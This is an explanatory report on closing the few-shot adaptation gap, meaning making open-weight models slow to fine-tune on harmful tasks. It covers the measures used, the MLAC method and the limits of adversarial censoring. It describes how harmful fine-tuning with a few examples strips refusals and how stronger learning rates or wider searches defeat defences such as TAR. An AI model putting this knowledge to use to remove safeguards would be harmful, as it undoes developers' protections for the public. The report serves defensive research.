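# The few-shot adaptation gap: making a pre-trained model slow to learn a harmful task

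## What is the few-shot adaptation gap, and why would anyone want to close it?

The few-shot adaptation gap is the difference in how well two AI models do a task after both have trained on the same few examples of it. One model was first pre-trained on a very large body of data, while the other has the same design but started untrained. The gap is usually wide, and this is usually welcome because it lets a hospital with a modest collection of labelled scans turn a model somebody else built into a working classifier. But the gap is just as useful to a person with a harmful purpose, so since 2022 researchers have looked for ways to close it on chosen harmful tasks while keeping the model useful for everything else.

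### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The layers turn an input into an output, such as a label, a picture or the next word of a text. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it.

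Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. A model in this state is a randomly initialised model. Training consists of one small step, repeated very many times. The model processes some examples, and a formula turns the mismatch between its outputs and the right answers into a single number, the loss. In classification the common choice is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Together these slopes form the gradient, and the program moves all the weights a little way downhill:

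θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training is slow if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, training overshoots and the loss may go up. This procedure is called gradient descent. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape at the position given by the weights.

Pre-training is large-scale gradient descent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning continues training from the pre-trained weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as a collection of X-ray images. Whoever does the fine-tuning chooses the learning rate, the length of training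 and which layers to update, and the original developer cannot know these choices in advance.

### Why a few examples are enough

A randomly initialised model trained on twenty labelled texts has to learn from those twenty what a word is, which words belong together and what the labels depend on. Many settings of its weights fit all twenty texts but fail on new ones. A pre-trained model has already learned most of this. Its layers turn raw input into useful features. In an image model, for example, the early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones detect faces or objects. The model only has to learn from the new examples which of these features matter for the task.

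Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put this in terms of information. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, written C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task at least that well. If the program may also use a model with weights θ, the shortest length becomes C(T_δ | θ). The difference,

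I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the information that the model holds about the task. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit on C(T_δ | θ). For language models of 3 to 32 billion weights, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks they tried, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. A handful of examples carries very little information, and it can suffice only where the weights supply the rest. The saving was uneven, though. Models fresh from pre-training typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get to their best performance, and the further training that developers add before release cut this by several orders of magnitude.

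Pre-training might help a model learn a new task by storing the answers or by making it a faster learner in general. *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, a 2021 study, separated the two effects by shuffling the labels of a task so that stored answers no longer fit. If a pre-trained model still learns the shuffled task faster than an untrained one, pre-training has improved learning itself. If it learns the original task faster than the shuffled one, stored knowledge is helping too. The study found both effects on tasks about word relations and facts, so deleting the stored facts would only partly close the gap.

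The few-shot adaptation gap concerns only fine-tuning, though "few-shot" also commonly describes prompting, where a user types a few worked examples into the model's input. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect lasts only while the examples remain in the input. Few-shot fine-tuning trains the model on the examples by gradient descent, which produces new weights that the user can keep, copy and share.

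### What changes once the weights are out

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. Open release lets researchers inspect the models, small organisations adapt them, and hospitals or firms run them without sending data to anyone. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies.

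Most protections depend on the developer still controlling access. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which gave the field its aim, reviewed them. A safety filter is separate software that scans the model's output, so anyone running the model on their own machine can delete it. Licences forbid harmful uses, but enforcing them requires identifying the violator and having legal reach over them. Meta vetted applicants for its Llama model, but the weights still appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Export controls on chips hamper pre-training much more than fine-tuning. Weights can also be stolen, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

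That leaves safety training, in which the developer teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Its effects stay in the weights when the model is shared, but further training or direct editing of the weights can remove them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed about 600 models altered by one such editing method in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A later count in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* was above 8,000.

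A listing doesn't show that anyone has misused the model, and some people want such models for security research. The evidence of harm is stronger for image generators. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. It is less clear how many people could misuse the largest models. Henderson and colleagues thought in 2023 that ordinary hardware was enough to adapt even those. Tse and colleagues, writing about the much larger models of 2026, think the compute and skill required limit this risk mainly to well-resourced actors.

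### The aim: no better than starting from scratch

If the weights will get out anyway, the developer can still try to make them a poor starting point for learning harmful tasks. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed this in 2022, in the first version of *Self-Destructing Models*, and called it task blocking. The developer changes training to impede adaptation to a harmful task while keeping performance on desired tasks. In the 2023 version, the goal is to make harmful fine-tuning so hard that an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". The model is meant to learn the harmful task poorly, not to destroy itself as the name suggests. Other papers call this immunization or tamper resistance, though tamper resistance also covers protecting a model's refusals. In this report, a blocking method is any such change made before release, and a blocked model is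 the result.

A blocking method can force an attacker to use more data or more computing time. Data is the attacker's main obstacle when examples of the harmful task are scarce and expensive to gather, and a good blocking method leaves the pre-trained model needing as many examples as a randomly initialized one. When examples are plentiful, even a randomly initialized model may eventually learn the task, and pre-training saves the attacker computing time. Henderson and colleagues defined both requirements and worked on the one for data, which is the few-shot adaptation gap.

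The gap is measured from a randomly initialised model because an attacker can always train from scratch. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a study of blocking in image models, argues that this makes training from scratch the worst outcome a developer can impose. If a blocked model did even worse than a random one after fine-tuning, the attacker would discard its weights and train the same architecture from random ones. Pushing the model below that baseline therefore does little more for the developer than waste the attacker's time until they notice. A result above the random model but below the ordinary pre-trained one counts as partial success for the attacker. Because both models use the same architecture and examples, and the formula for the gap requires equal effort to find a good set-up for each, any remaining difference comes from the released weights.

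"From scratch" here means training random weights on the attacker's own small set of examples, not repeating a pre-training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also assumes that the attacker has no other pre-trained model to use, which is often false.

A gap of zero does not make the harm impossible. If a task is so easy that a random model can learn it from the examples at hand, a model with a gap of zero can learn it too. More data or more training will also weaken a defence. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

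The developer must also know what to block. Henderson and colleagues assume that somebody has defined the harmful task in advance and that the developer has data for it. People will disagree about which uses are harmful, and a collection of harmful examples can distress those who label it and is a hazard if it leaks. The method isn't guaranteed to work against uses that nobody foresaw. Some harmful tasks are very similar to desired ones, such as attacking and defending a computer system, so it may be hard to slow the learning of one without slowing the other.

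### Learning an ability and losing a refusal

An attacker may fine-tune a model for either of two purposes. The first is to teach it a task it cannot yet do. For example, an image classifier trained to name everyday objects cannot guess a person's sexual orientation from a photograph, which is one of the misuses that worry Deng and colleagues. The classifier has no refusals to remove, so fine-tuning has to teach it the task, and pre-training makes that faster. The few-shot adaptation gap was designed for this case. It compares the pre-trained model with a randomly initialized one, which also has to learn the task and differs only in its starting weights.

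In the second case, the model already has the ability but has learned to withhold it. A chatbot may have picked up dangerous chemistry in pre-training and then learned in safety training to decline to discuss it, so the attacker does not need to teach it any chemistry. Peter Henderson described in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) how ten harmful examples, at a cost of 20 cents, overrode many of the safety features of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Ten examples cannot have taught the model what it then told its users about explosives and malware, so it must already have had that knowledge.

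This fits a widespread view, which *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls dominant, that fine-tuning mostly brings out what the model learned in pre-training and adds little knowledge. Critics point to tasks on which performance keeps rising through a great deal of fine-tuning, but the view is hard to dispute for refusals. Safety training may hide a harmful capability and leave the information behind it intact, which *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives as one proposed explanation for why refusals are so easy to remove.

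The random model is a poor baseline in this second case because it neither refuses nor answers, and it still produces gibberish after ten examples. To reach a gap of zero on "answers dangerous chemistry questions", a developer would have to remove the chemistry from the weights or make it inaccessible to fine-tuning. Training the model to refuse more firmly would do neither. Researchers who try to protect refusals therefore tend to ask instead how much fine-tuning the model withstands before it complies.

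The two can also respond differently to the same defence. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that leaving a whole field of science out of the training data gives fairly durable protection, but leaving out data related to simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not.

In some intermediate cases, a developer lets a model acquire an ability and then tries to suppress or erase it before release. Fine-tuning that restores the ability is called relearning. It can be as slow as learning something new or as quick as removing a refusal, depending on how much of the ability remains in the weights.

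## How is the gap measured?

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed a formula for the gap and another for computing time. Few later studies use either formula. Most compare a blocked model with an unblocked one and leave out the random model. The same defence can look weak or nearly complete depending on which models are compared.

### The gap in performance

For a task with n training examples, the formula is

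E_n(θ) = max_{f∈F} M(f(θ, D_n)) − max_{f∈F} M(f(θ_r, D_n))

θ stands for the weights of the released model and θ_r for random weights in the same architecture. D_n is a set of n examples of the task. An adaptation procedure f is a complete recipe for fine-tuning, with every setting fixed, and f(θ, D_n) is the model that comes out of it. M scores that model on examples it has not trained on, and a higher score is better. F is the whole set of recipes open to the attacker, who tries them and keeps the best result, hence the maximum. Each starting point gets a maximum of its own, because a recipe that suits pre-trained weights may suit random ones badly. A clumsily trained random model would make the gap look wider than it is.

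The overall gap is the average over N different data sizes:

E(θ) = (1/N) Σ_n E_n(θ)

On a harmful task the developer wants this to be zero or less. On desired tasks it should stay as large as before.

Suppose that the harmful task is to sort texts into two classes, and that M is accuracy. All the numbers here are invented.

| Examples (n) | Unblocked | Blocked | Random | Gap, unblocked | Gap, blocked |
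|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.17 | about 0.003 |

Blocking removed about 98% of the average gap. The blocked model still gets 67% of the texts right after an attacker trains it on 100 examples, but a model that started from random weights does slightly better, so none of that accuracy comes from the developer's pre-training.

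A gap of 0.003 misses the target of zero, but no experiment of ordinary size could tell the two apart. On a test set of 1,000 texts, an accuracy of 0.63 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the choice of training examples adds more noise. Henderson and colleagues therefore repeated their whole search six times, with different random seeds and subsets of the data, and reported confidence intervals.

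The average can also hide differences between data sizes, so it is safer to look at the gap at each size. If the gap is 0.10 at ten examples and −0.10 at a hundred, the average is zero, but an attacker with only ten examples would still gain a good deal from the released weights.

The measure is informative only if pre-training normally helps a model learn the harmful task. Henderson and colleagues used a collection of professional biographies, where the harmful task was to identify the subject's gender. A random model passed 90% accuracy after ten examples, presumably because the pronouns revealed the gender, so pre-training could add almost nothing. Any model, blocked or not, would have had a gap near zero. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the task hard enough.

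### The gap in computing time

For an attacker who has plenty of harmful examples and wants to save computing time, Henderson and colleagues fix the performance p to be reached and compare costs:

E_p(θ) = C(F, θ_r, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C is the amount of computation used to try procedures from F, starting from the given weights, until a model reaches p. The unit may be arithmetic operations, training steps, hours or the number of procedures tried. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a random model needs 40,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy, an unblocked one 2,000 and a blocked one 35,000. Blocking then reduces the saving over the random model from 38,000 steps to 5,000. As before, the goal is a saving of zero or less.

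A defence can do well on one formula and badly on the other. Suppose a blocked model learns the harmful task as well as an ordinary one but takes twenty times as many steps. By the compute formula, the blocked model may have lost most of its advantage. But a training run on fifty examples is very short, so an attacker with few examples can easily make it twenty times longer. If F contains such long runs, the data formula gives the same gap as before blocking.

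The compute formula also fails if the random model never reaches p. In the table above, that model stops at 0.68, so the compute it needs to reach p = 0.80 is infinite. The formula then gives an infinite compute saving for any model that eventually reaches 0.80, however slowly.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) uses a different baseline, one with no pre-trained network. The attacker uses linear probing, which freezes the released network and trains a single linear layer on its features. The model counts as immunized if this is harder than training the same kind of layer directly on the raw input, such as the pixels of an image. The definition covers only attackers who keep the network frozen, so a model can satisfy it and still help someone who fine-tunes every layer.

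### Measures that leave out the random model

*IMMA* (2023), a study of image generators, introduced the similarity gap ratio. The attacker fine-tunes a generator on pictures of some concept, such as one painter's style, and M then scores how similar the new images are to reference images x_r. With x_A for the images from the unblocked model after fine-tuning and x_I for those from the blocked one, the ratio is

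SGR = [M(x_r, x_A) − M(x_r, x_I)] / M(x_r, x_A)

The same ratio works for any score. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate it from U(M), model M's performance on the harmful task after adaptation, and give it as a percentage. Zero means blocking made no difference, and a negative value means the blocked model learned the harmful task better than the original.

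In the invented example at n = 50, blocking shrinks the gap from 0.18 to 0.01, closing about 94% of it. The ratio is only (0.80 − 0.63) / 0.80, or about 21%, which on its own makes the defence look weak.

The discrepancy comes from the denominator. Let U, B and R be the scores of the unblocked, blocked and random models after fine-tuning. The share of the gap closed is (U − B)/(U − R), and therefore

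SGR = (share of the gap closed) × (U − R)/U

At n = 50 the last factor is 0.18/0.80, or 0.225, so even a perfect defence, which would lower the blocked model's score to the random model's 0.62, would have a ratio of only 22.5%. On a task with a thousand classes, where a random model scores close to zero after a few examples, the factor is close to 1 and the two measures nearly agree. A ratio of 21% can therefore mean almost complete success on one task and almost complete failure on another, and the random model's score is needed to tell which. A high ratio may also mislead. With U = 0.80, B = 0.40 and R = 0.05, the ratio is 50%, but the attacker still gains 35 points of accuracy from the released weights.

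The choice of scale matters for the same reason. *IMMA* compared images using two existing vision models, CLIP and DINO. Over eight artistic styles, the ratio averaged 5.5% on CLIP similarity and about 23% on DINO similarity for the same generators. Over ten kinds of object, it averaged 11% on CLIP and 42% on DINO. The study also used an image classifier to look for the object after three passes of fine-tuning. The classifier found it in 45.5% of the unblocked models' images and 2.2% of the blocked models'. Putting those accuracies into the formula gives 95%. The scales differ in how far a score can fall, because two unrelated pictures usually have a CLIP similarity well above zero, whereas a classifier hardly ever detects a parachute where there is none.

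Because both models go through the same attack, a new training setting can change the ratio by affecting either model. If the setting makes the unblocked model learn worse, the ratio drops even though the blocked model has learned nothing more. For classifiers, Li and colleagues report both accuracies beside the ratio, so readers can check which model changed.

DropRatio compares the harm to the attacker with the harm to everyone else. *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes* (Zheng, Yang and Yeh, 2024) defines it as the accuracy lost to blocking on the restricted classes divided by the accuracy lost on the other classes, both measured after few-shot training. The paper calculates the ratio for the version of the model whose accuracy drop on the other classes is closest to a fixed β, usually 2%. If the desired tasks in the invented example lose 2 points,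 the DropRatio at n = 50 is 17/2 = 8.5. A method that damages everything equally gets a ratio of 1, so simply ruining the model does not produce a high score.

But a small denominator can inflate the ratio. A loss of 17 points divided by a loss of half a point would give 34. With one of the learning methods that Zheng and colleagues tested, the loss on the other classes had not reached 2% by the end of the blocking run, so they used the last version instead. The ratio is also easy to mistake for a percentage, and in places the paper itself gives an average ratio of 7.65 as a performance loss of 7.65%. DropRatio also doesn't depend on how well the random model does. In the example, it would still be 8.5 if the random model reached only 0.30, even though most of the gap would remain.

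For language models, researchers more often measure how long the attack takes. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) has the developer choose a harmfulness score and a threshold φ, the most harm they will accept. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful fine-tuning takes it over φ, and weak resistance if it stays at or below φ for a large number of steps, preferably more than the attacker can pay for. The paper recommends setting φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. It also allows a looser threshold, where the defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but treats this as a first research goal rather than an actual defence.

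Weak resistance is the second term of the compute formula alone, not subtracted from the random model's compute. It depends heavily on the learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned several defended language models at a range of rates and tested them on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. One had been defended with TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. It was still at 31% accuracy after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but reached 62% in about 66 steps at the highest.

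Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, measure how harmful a model becomes after fine-tuning instead of counting steps. They run 40 fine-tuning trials for each model and attack, discard those in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, falls by more than 10% from its pre-attack score, and report the highest harmfulness among the rest. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. This measure is the first maximum in the 2023 formula, with the limit on MMLU-Pro loss added as a condition.

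The result is a level rather than a difference, so a weak model can look well defended. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, against 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version. The small model refused about as rarely as the large one, but its harmful answers were of lower quality. Interpreting a defended model's result therefore requires the result for an undefended model of the same size and family. It also requires the defended model's exam score before the attack, because the 10% allowance starts from that score. If the defence has already cut much of the model's ability, the attacker's trials have a lower standard to meet.

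All the measures so far reduce an attack to one result. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object that a model which stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one which fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They test the model every 100 steps and compute

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

over the whole fine-tuning run. Safety is the error rate on questions about hazardous biology, and capability is the average accuracy on three general exams. They multiply the two at each moment before integrating. If they took the area under each curve first and multiplied afterwards, a model could score well by being safe early in the run and capable late in it, without ever being both. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358. Over 500 steps an integral of this kind would run to a hundred or more, so the time axis must have been rescaled to a length of one,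 and the result is in effect an average.

Small differences in this integral mean little. Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per exam, and changing a single training setting moved one model's score by 0.022. The best of their three purpose-built defences beat an undefended model from the same family by 0.005. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special protection against fine-tuning, ranked first.

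| Measure | What it compares | Random model? | Invented example, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot adaptation gap | Released and random weights after training on the same data | Yes | 0.18 before blocking, 0.01 after |
| Compute saved | Cost of reaching performance p from random and from released weights | Yes | Needs training times |
| Similarity gap ratio | Blocked and unblocked model after the same attack | No | 21% |
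| DropRatio | Loss on harmful and on desired tasks | No | 8.5, if desired tasks lose 2 points |
| Steps to a threshold | Length of the attack and the attacker's budget | No | Needs a training curve |
| Harmfulness under a utility limit | Worst result among attacks that leave the model capable | No | Needs exam scores |
| Tamper resistance integral | Safety times capability throughout the attack | No | Needs the whole run |

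### How the search budget changes the result

The gap depends on the set of recipes F being considered. Henderson and colleagues use the size of F as a rough proxy for the attacker's resources. They allowed 50 trials, using software that chose the next recipe based on earlier results, and scored every trial on the full evaluation set. An attacker with ten labelled examples would not have such a set to tune on, but the researchers deliberately gave the attacker this advantage. Tuning on the full set also helps the random model, so it raises both terms of the formula and may increase or decrease the difference between them.

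Adding recipes to F can never lower a maximum. Whether the gap grows depends on which model has more to gain. A random model can learn little from fifty examples, so its score may rise only from 0.62 to 0.63 however long the search goes on. A blocked model still has features from pre-training in its weights, and an unusual recipe may bring them back into use. Suppose one recipe in 200 does so and raises the blocked model's score from 0.63 to 0.78. An attacker who picks 50 recipes at random will miss every such recipe with probability 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so a study with that budget will most likely report a gap of 0.01. With 500 recipes, the chance of missing them all is about 8%, and a study of the same model will most likely report a gap of 0.15.

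For this reason, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* advises researchers to test a wide range of learning rates, from one too low for the model to learn anything to one high enough to ruin it. More trials do not always produce a stronger attack, though. Hossain and colleagues added two optimisers (variants of gradient descent) to one search, and the attack became no stronger. Giving the attacker 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 raised the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Researchers should therefore report both the amount of data and the number of trials with each result.

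### Why studies of large language models skip the random model

Henderson and colleagues used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a classification task that a model with random weights can learn. The baseline, a short fine-tuning run from random weights, would also take little compute for a large chatbot, but the model would still produce gibberish even after a few thousand examples.

Starting from scratch would realistically require a new pre-training run, which studies of language models usually assume the attacker cannot afford. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* states this assumption explicitly and leaves richer attackers to controls on computing power. Rosati and colleagues also exclude richer attackers, as well as those who can train a fresh model on the released model's outputs. If the attacker will never start from scratch, whether the attack fits the budget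 matters more than whether the released weights are better than random ones.

A more basic difficulty is that a blocked chatbot must still write good English to do its desired tasks, and this gives it a large head start on any harmful task that consists of writing. The gap between it and a random model will therefore stay wide however well the blocking works, and no useful language model could meet a target of zero.

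On a multiple-choice test, the score from guessing can substitute for the random model's score, and it requires no training. The hazardous-biology questions that Rosati and colleagues used have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average, and several of their defended models were close to that before the attack. A rise to over 60% after fine-tuning then shows roughly how much the attacker gained from the weights, which a comparison with an undefended model would not show. Guessing is still too low a baseline, because some of the rise may come from general reading skill. A model with the same pre-training except for the hazardous subject would be a fairer baseline, but far more expensive to make.

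### Does a collapsed model count as blocked?

Fine-tuning sometimes wrecks a model, which may then repeat a single word or fail at questions it used to answer easily. Such a model is useless to an attacker, but whether it counts as a success for the defence depends on the score used.

In the 2023 formula, a collapsed model does badly on the harmful task and so gets a low M. The attacker discards that run and keeps a better one, so collapse affects the result only if every recipe in F causes it. Scores based on refusal can have the opposite problem, since a broken model may stop refusing and be scored as harmful. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost utility and picked the run that looked most harmful, they got a version of Qwen3-8B whose exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%. They concede that a successful attack need not always preserve general ability, but defend the limit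 as a practical guard against runs that merely exploit the harmfulness score. Rosati and colleagues keep such runs in their results but mark each one in which perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, has more than doubled.

Dahlgren and Muhamed have the reverse problem, because they count wrong answers about hazardous biology as safety, and a broken model gives many wrong answers. Their TAR model had an average safety of 0.917, so it answered about 8% of the questions correctly. Guessing among four options would have given 25%, so the model must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Multiplying safety by capability, which averaged only 0.144, put the model in last place with a score of 0.145. A model that guessed on every exam would have scored about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, if all the questions had four options.

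This penalty follows from their definition, which requires a tamper-resistant model to keep its general abilities while someone is attacking it. That requirement is wrong for the few-shot adaptation gap, because the developer has no reason to want the attacker's copy to stay capable. A model that worked well as released but lost its general abilities under any harmful fine-tuning would be close to ideal, yet the integral would give it a low score.

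Collapse can reasonably count as blocking only under certain conditions. The model must work well when the developer releases it, since otherwise the defence has only made a bad model. It must also collapse across the whole search, and before it has learned the harmful task. One ruined run is weak evidence, because a high enough learning rate will ruin an undefended model too, and the attacker can start again from the original download with gentler settings. The model should also survive fine-tuning for harmless purposes. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists this last condition as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected against attackers, but adds that people with harmless aims would then have a strong motive to undo the protection.

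## Did the first method close the gap?

The first method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), very nearly closed the gap in its first test. Henderson and colleagues published it together with their formula for the gap. MLAC combines two older techniques, one for removing information from a network's features and one for training a network so that it will learn quickly later. They applied it to a very small language model, then fine-tuned the model to guess people's gender from their biographies. The model guessed gender about as well as one with random weights, and it could still identify people's professions.

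### Censoring the features

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, wanted to keep sensitive facts out of automated decisions. In one experiment, a network had to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, without relying on the person's gender. Deleting the gender column is not enough, because other columns correlate with gender. So they trained several networks together. An encoder turns each record into a set of features, and an adversary predicts gender from those features. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to improve its predictions and the encoder's weights to make them worse. An encoder that gave everybody identical features would defeat any adversary, so the loss also includes a term for how well another network can predict income from the features.

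This method, adversarial censoring, can appear to work when it has failed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used it to hide facts about a text's writer. By the end of training, their adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the same censored features did substantially better. The encoder had learned to defeat that particular adversary, but its features still contained the information. Stronger censoring may not solve this. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019), censoring lowered accuracy on the main task as well as on the hidden one, and increasing its strength did not help.

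In those experiments, the encoder stayed fixed after censoring. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain the encoder too, so a fact missing from the features at release may return after a few steps of fine-tuning. Adversarial censoring does not protect against this, because its loss depends only on the features before fine-tuning.

### Training for what happens after fine-tuning

The other technique does account for later fine-tuning. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in one or a few steps. This kind of training is called meta-learning because it aims to change how a model will learn. Chelsea Finn later co-wrote the paper on self-destructing models.

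MAML has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples of one task. With a single step, it turns the starting weights θ into

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

The outer loop measures the loss of the fine-tuned weights θ′ on new examples of the task. It then goes back and changes the starting weights so that the same fine-tuning would have ended with a lower loss:

θ ← θ − β∇_θ L(θ′)

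Here α and β are the learning rates of the two loops. The program discards θ′, keeps only θ, and repeats the process with other tasks.

The outer gradient is harder to compute than an ordinary one, because θ′ itself depends on θ. For one inner step, the chain rule gives

∇_θ L(θ′) = (I − αH) ∇L(θ′)

The gradient on the right is the ordinary one, taken at θ′. I is the identity matrix, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss at θ, which describe how the slope for each weight changes as the weights change. The outer loop therefore responds to the loss's curvature as well as its slope. Each extra inner step adds another such factor, so a long inner loop takes a lot of computation. Finn and colleagues also tried leaving H out. On a test of recognising new kinds of object from one picture of each, accuracy fell only from 48.7% to 48.1%, and the network computations ran about a third faster.

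Their simplest demonstration used sine waves of different heights and phases. After MAML training, a network could fine-tune on five points from a new wave and reproduce the whole wave, including regions with no points. A network pre-trained in the ordinary way on the same family of waves could not. The MAML network also kept improving over further fine-tuning steps, although its training had included only one.

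MLAC uses the same two loops but reverses the sign for the harmful task, so the outer loop searches for starting weights from which fine-tuning on that task ends with a high loss.

### How MLAC works, step by step

The model has a body, which turns text into features, and a small output layer, which turns the features into an answer. MLAC uses one body, with weights θ, and two output layers, w_d for the desired task and w_h for the harmful one. The developer needs labelled examples of both tasks. Each step of the outer loop goes as follows.

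1. The program copies the current body and attaches the harmful output layer w_h.
2. It fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for K steps at a learning rate α_h. This is the simulated attacker. It produces a series of K models, each one step further into the attack.
3. It tests every model in the series on a separate batch of harmful examples, which gives the losses ℓ_h¹ to ℓ_hᴷ.
4. It measures the loss ℓ_d of the original body, before any of this fine-tuning, on the desired task.
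5. It updates the original body and discards the copies.

The update to the body is

θ ← θ − η∇_θ [ ℓ_d − (1/K) Σ_k ℓ_hᵏ ]

Because of the minus sign inside the brackets, this step lowers the loss on the desired task and raises the average loss of the simulated attacker. The program also updates the output layers, changing w_d to lower the desired loss and w_h to lower the attacker's loss.

The method adjusts the attacker's learning rate α_h in the same direction as the output layer w_h. If the rate were fixed, the body might become unsuited only to that rate, and a real attacker could get round the defence by choosing another. Learning both the rate and the output layer keeps the simulated attacker close to the best settings as the body changes. Averaging the loss over all K models means it has to be high throughout the simulated attack. This matters because a real attacker could stop at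 any point and keep the best version.

Without the desired-task loss, ℓ_d, the easiest way to raise the attacker's loss would be to make the network produce the same features for every text. Including ℓ_d prevents this, at least for features that the desired task needs. But the program measures ℓ_d before any fine-tuning, so this term protects only what the model can do on release. Nothing in the formula preserves the model's ability to learn other useful tasks later.

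If K is zero, the simulated attacker never changes the body. The method then reduces to adversarial censoring, which trains an output layer to predict the harmful answer from the body's features and trains the body to make that prediction fail.

### Why confident wrong answers leak the right ones

When a task has only two possible answers, maximising the loss can produce a model that still reveals the correct one. A model with no information about the answer gives each label a probability of 0.5, and its cross-entropy loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. An outer loop that maximises the loss will therefore move towards the second model, and an attacker can get the right answer from that model every time by swapping the two labels.

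MLAC therefore includes a calibration step. Before measuring each of the attacker's losses, the program multiplies the model's raw outputs by a correction W, choosing the value between −1 and 1 that gives the lowest loss on that batch. A correction of −1 reverses a flipped model's outputs and cuts its loss from 4.6 to about 0.01, so flipping the labels no longer helps the outer loop.

A correction of 0 is also allowed. It gives both labels a probability of 0.5 whatever the model's outputs, so the calibrated loss can never be above 0.69. The outer loop can reach this ceiling only if the outputs contain no information about the harmful task that this kind of correction could use. Finding the best W is a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. The program can also differentiate the solution, so the gradient for θ includes the effect of the correction.

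The ceiling also prevents a second kind of false success. Suppose K is 16 and one model's loss is 11 after the first step and 0.1 after each of the other fifteen. Its average loss is 0.78, higher than the 0.69 of a model that learns nothing in all sixteen steps. Without a ceiling, the outer loop would treat the first model as better blocked, even though the attacker overcomes the defence at the second step. In the experiment, however, calibration improved blocking only modestly.

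### Biographies without pronouns

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny to reduce computation. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, mainly for classifying and analysing text rather than writing it. According to *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019), the tiny version has two layers and about 4 million weights, while the standard version has 110 million.

The texts came from a collection that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built for *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of gender bias in recruitment software. They searched a large archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and collected 397,340 English biographies from 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Half of the biographies are no longer than 72 tokens (words or parts of words).

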